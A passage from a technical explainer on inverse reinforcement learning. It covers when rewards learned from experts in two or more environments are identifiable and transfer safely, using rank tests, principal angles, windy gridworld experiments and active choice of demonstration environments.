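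γE_T[Φ(s′)|s,a] − Φ(s) = γE_T′[Φ′(s′)|s,a] − Φ′(s) for every s and a.

This is the earlier condition for a harmless residual, with Ψ = Φ′ − Φ. A reward that fits both experts is therefore safe to use under T′. Whether it is safe in a third environment depends on which potentials satisfy the equation.

### The swapped choice, seen twice

In the swapped choice, G and B lead only to themselves before and after the swap, so Φ and Φ′ must agree in both. Action a1 leads from S to G under T and to B under T′, and a2 does the reverse. This gives two equations at S:

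0.9Φ(G) − Φ(S) = 0.9Φ(B) − Φ′(S)

0.9Φ(B) − Φ(S) = 0.9Φ(G) − Φ′(S)

Subtracting one from the other gives Φ(G) = Φ(B). With Φ = cV*, these potentials are 10c and 0, so c must be 0.

The expert's behaviour also shows this directly. Under a reward with absorption strength c, a2 would lead by 9 − 18c after the swap, but the expert's choice probabilities show a lead of 9. If the expert were strictly optimal, its choice of a2 would show only that the lead isn't negative, which allows any c up to 1/2.

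A constant added to every reward and the potential at S both remain free. The potential adds the same amount to both actions in S, so it can't affect the agent's choice if the agent passes through S only once, but it can if a new transition returns to S. Suppose a2 now leaves the agent in S, a1 leads to G, and the learned reward contains an extra d for each action in S. Leaving at once is worth d + 9 and waiting forever is worth 10d, so the agent never leaves if d is above 1.

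### Counting shared terms

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if every solution to the equation for Φ and Φ′ has at least one of the two constant. They prove that two experts, one in each environment, then determine the reward up to a constant. The environments may differ in their transitions, their discount factors or both.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this definition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the test places the matrix I − γT_a for the first environment next to the corresponding matrix for the second, then stacks these pairs for all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

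The rank is the number of independent absorbed terms across the two environments. Each environment has |S| of them, one for each free number in the potential. A constant belongs to both sets, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. Each drop below that means another independent term fits both experts. The swapped choice has three states, and its rank is 4 rather than the maximum of 5 because the extra reward at S also fits both experts.

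Pairs of randomly generated environments pass the test easily. In 100 such pairs, with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the maximum. A pair of gridworlds with 100 cells also passed, although they differed only in how often the agent slipped to a neighbouring cell (slip parameters of 0.2 and 0.4).

If the two experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition simplifies to the matrix of differences between actions having rank |S| − 1. This is also the condition for one expert to determine a state-only reward, so a second expert with a different discount factor can replace the assumption that the reward ignores the action. Neither the second expert nor that assumption would help with the gamble between A and C, because the matrix's rank is too low there.

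### A second expert whose actions hardly matter

The rank test gives a yes or no answer and requires the learner to know both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second expert to their two-state example to show what can go wrong with finite data. The opposite reward, which is −1 in state 1 instead of 1, fitted the first expert perfectly.

In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except after action 0 in state 0, when the probability is 0.25 + β. For any β above zero, the rank is 3, so the pair passes the test and only the true reward, up to a constant, fits both experts. At β = 0, the actions have no effect in either environment, and the opposite reward also fits both experts.

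When β is small, the correct answer again depends on a tiny difference in behaviour. At β = 0.01, the second expert must visit state 0 nearly 200,000 times before its choices there are two standard errors from an even split.

In this example, a reward with absorption strength c gives 1 − c in state 1, so the log-odds of action 0 are about −0.9β(1 − c). To find c, the learner divides the measured log-odds by 0.9β. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the log-odds becomes an error of about 1.1 in c, enough for the learner to mistake the true reward for one with complete absorption.

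An algorithm that accepts any reward for which both experts are nearly optimal may also accept the opposite reward. At β = 0.1, the second expert's discounted return under that reward, including the entropy bonus, is only about 0.013 below the optimum. At β = 0.01, it is about 0.0001 below. The reward still transfers badly to the new environment.

Cao and colleagues warned that their result is only as stable as the system of equations it relies on. Estimated transitions cause a related problem, because small sampling errors nearly always raise the rank to its maximum. Even at β = 0, a learner that estimated the transitions by counting would probably find a rank of 3 and conclude that the reward was determined.

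*Identifiability and generalizability* deals with this by requiring a margin. The rank condition holds for the true transitions if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds εγ√(2|A|), where ε bounds the estimation error for each action, γ is the larger discount factor, and |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. The margin guards against false passes but doesn't show how well a reward learned from limited demonstrations will transfer.

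### The angle between two environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure an angle instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. An absorbed term is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so it can be treated as a direction in a space with |S||A| dimensions. The absorbed terms of one environment form a subspace, like a line or a plane through the origin.

Principal angles describe how two such subspaces are tilted relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is zero exactly when the environments share another absorbed term, which is when the rank test fails.

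In the two-state example, the second angle is about 0.4° at β = 0.01, 3.8° at β = 0.1 and 36° at β = 0.75, the largest possible value. At β = 0 the angle is zero, even though the transition probabilities are far apart.

Suppose each expert's policy is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, with the entropy bonus included. Theorem 3.10 then bounds the loss in any new environment by

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

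where θ₂ is the second principal angle and η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the size of the problem.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. If the first expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward, that reward lies in a narrow strip around the rewards that fit the expert exactly. The second expert gives another strip, and the learned reward must lie where the two overlap. The overlap is a small square if the strips cross at a right angle, but a long, thin diamond if they are almost parallel. A reward near the tip of the diamond can be far from the true one even though both experts are nearly optimal for it. The opposite reward is one such reward when β is small.

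Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 weakens the guarantee by a factor of about 100. The formula is much less useful for predicting an actual loss, because σ can be extremely small. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, two of the factors in σ alone multiply to about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that they describe the worst case.

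A learner with only one expert instead needs every principal angle between the training environment and the new one to be small, because the potentials it can't rule out are then nearly harmless in the new environment too.

### North wind and east wind

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the angle on a 6-by-6 grid with four moves. After each move, wind pushes the agent one cell further with probability β. The wind blows north for one expert and east for the other, with the same β. At β = 0 the two environments would be identical, so the second expert would add data but no new constraint.

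They used wind strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and gave the learner 10³, 10⁴, 10⁵ or 10⁶ demonstrations from each expert, each 100 steps long. They repeated the experiment 10 times with different true rewards, each of which assigned +1 or −1 at random to 10 of the 144 state-action pairs.

The learning algorithm starts from a random reward. In each round it computes a soft-optimal policy for each wind and compares how often that policy and the expert visit each state-action pair. It then raises the reward for pairs the expert visits more often than the policy does and lowers it for pairs the expert visits less often.

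They then trained new policies on the learned reward in two other environments. In one, a wind of strength 1 pushes south. The other has no wind, but the actions are shifted, so "right" moves the agent down, "down" moves it left, "left" moves it up and "up" moves it right.

As the training winds grew stronger, the second angle grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one, and the loss fell in both test environments. More demonstrations also brought the learned reward closer to the true one. When the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the random starting reward, as expected if the demonstrations hardly constrain some of the potentials.

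Changing β also changes how much each training environment resembles the test environments, but this can't easily explain the result with shifted actions. The test grid for that result has no wind, so a strong wind in training made the experts' transitions less like the grid's, yet their demonstrations still gave the better reward.

The angle mattered more for the shifted actions than for the south wind. The shape of the potentials may explain this, though Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't discuss it. If a potential rises by k with every step north or east, a gust from either training wind raises it by the same amount. The two experts' demonstrations can then reveal the potential only at the edges of the grid, where a wind can't push the agent any farther.

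Away from the edges, the south wind moves the agent one cell down whichever action it takes, so the residual from this potential is the same for every action and favours none of them. With shifted actions, "right" lowers the potential instead of raising it and "left" does the reverse, so the residual favours "right" over "left" by 4γk. A pair of training winds can therefore leave a potential that does harm under some changes but not others.

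The experiment also needed a lot of data. Even the smallest dataset contains 100,000 steps from each expert, an average of about 700 for each state-action pair. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, since the algorithm fits the expert's observed visits, including their random variation. They suggest using a reward with fewer free parameters.

### When the wind is part of the state

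*Identifiability and generalizability* uses a different windy gridworld, in which the wind changes direction at random and the agent can see the current direction. Each state combines a cell with a wind direction, giving 400 states. The experts' environments differ in how often each wind direction occurs.

No number of experts can determine the reward here. Suppose the learned reward adds 1 whenever the wind blows north. The agent can't influence the wind, so every policy collects the same expected bonus. The paper proves that the same failure occurs whenever a state variable evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the other variables.

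The bonus does no harm as long as the agent does not influence the wind. Under the paper's test for transfer, every reward that fits the existing experts is safe in a third environment if an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. In the windy gridworld, four experts were enough to pass this test for new wind distributions, and adding more made no difference. The paper conjectures that the number of experts needed is related to the number of wind directions.

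The same distinction appears in the paper's model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity changes at random. With 400 states, the rank for two experts is 552, below the 799 needed to determine the payoffs. A third environment with much larger productivity shocks still passes the transfer test.

### Choosing where the expert performs

If the angle between environments matters so much, the learner should help choose where the expert demonstrates. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this for state-only rewards and strictly optimal experts. They show that if the learner can choose any transitions, a logarithmic number of environments is enough to determine the reward up to a constant and a positive scale. If it must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step is close to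 optimal.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to soft-optimal experts and rewards that may depend on the action. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to yield the most new information and collects a demonstration there.

How much information demonstrations in an environment give about a change in the reward depends on how strongly that change would alter the soft-optimal policy. An absorbed term wouldn't alter the policy at all, so the demonstrations give no information about it. For the second expert in the two-state example, the information is proportional to β², so halving β means the learner needs about four times as many demonstrations.

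After the first phase, the guaranteed loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. An environment outside the list can have additional loss from terms that none of the available environments expose. More demonstrations don't reduce this additional loss, just as they wouldn't reveal the extra reward at S in the swapped choice.

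The experiments compare four kinds of training set, each with 10 environments of 20 states and 5 actions:

- In equivalent environments, the absorbed terms are the same everywhere. All methods did about equally well, and choosing brought nothing.
- In similar environments, rewards learned in one transfer well to the others, though not perfectly.
- In uniformly diverse environments, rewards transfer poorly between every pair. The selection rule ended up visiting all of them about equally often.
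- In arbitrarily diverse environments, some pairs are close and others far apart. Choosing helped most here, and the rule favoured environments that either transferred well to many others or were very unlike the rest.

After 100 demonstrations, the experimenters tested the results on 1,000 environments not in the training set. The table gives the largest loss in any of them, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
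|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| First cycling, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the set of environments is uniformly diverse, seeing the expert in several of them matters much more than actively choosing which ones. Compared with cycling through the environments, active choice from the start lowers the worst-case loss by only 9% in a uniformly diverse set, but by 36% in an arbitrarily diverse one. In the last two rows, where the reward was learned from a single environment, optimising it for each new environment gave a larger worst-case loss than reusing a copy of the expert's old policy.

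The paper claims that active choice needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. This matches its maze result of 20 chosen demonstrations against 100. But that result comes from the version that chooses actively from the start, and the guarantees don't cover that version. The version that cycles first caught up only after about 60 demonstrations, so it saved fewer. The paper concludes that its cycling phase is longer than necessary.

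### One reward, one temperature

All of these methods that use several environments assume that the expert's reward stays the same. Suppose that the reward for being in G doubles from 1 to 2 when the outcomes of a1 and a2 are swapped. The expert's choices then show that a1 led by 9 before the swap and that a2 leads by 18 after it. A learner that assumes a single reward can explain both by giving G a reward of 1.5 and adding 4.5 to the reward for a2. The fit is perfect, so the learner cannot tell from the data that the expert never had this preference for a2.

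Active choice also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If that assumption is correct, it can resolve ambiguities that more demonstrations can't. In the investment model, the payoff can be recovered exactly if it is known to be a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, even though the unrestricted payoffs fail the rank test. If the assumption is wrong, no set of weights gives the true reward.

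The learner must also know the temperature λ, which sets how random the expert's choices are. Using the same wrong λ for both experts only rescales the learned reward. But if the expert's λ doubles after the swap without the learner knowing, a2 appears to lead by 4.5 instead of 9. The learner then gives G a reward of 0.75 and a2 a penalty of 2.25, which is the reward with c = 0.25. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantee to experts that deviate from the assumed model, but the error caused by the deviation remains however many demonstrations the learner collects.
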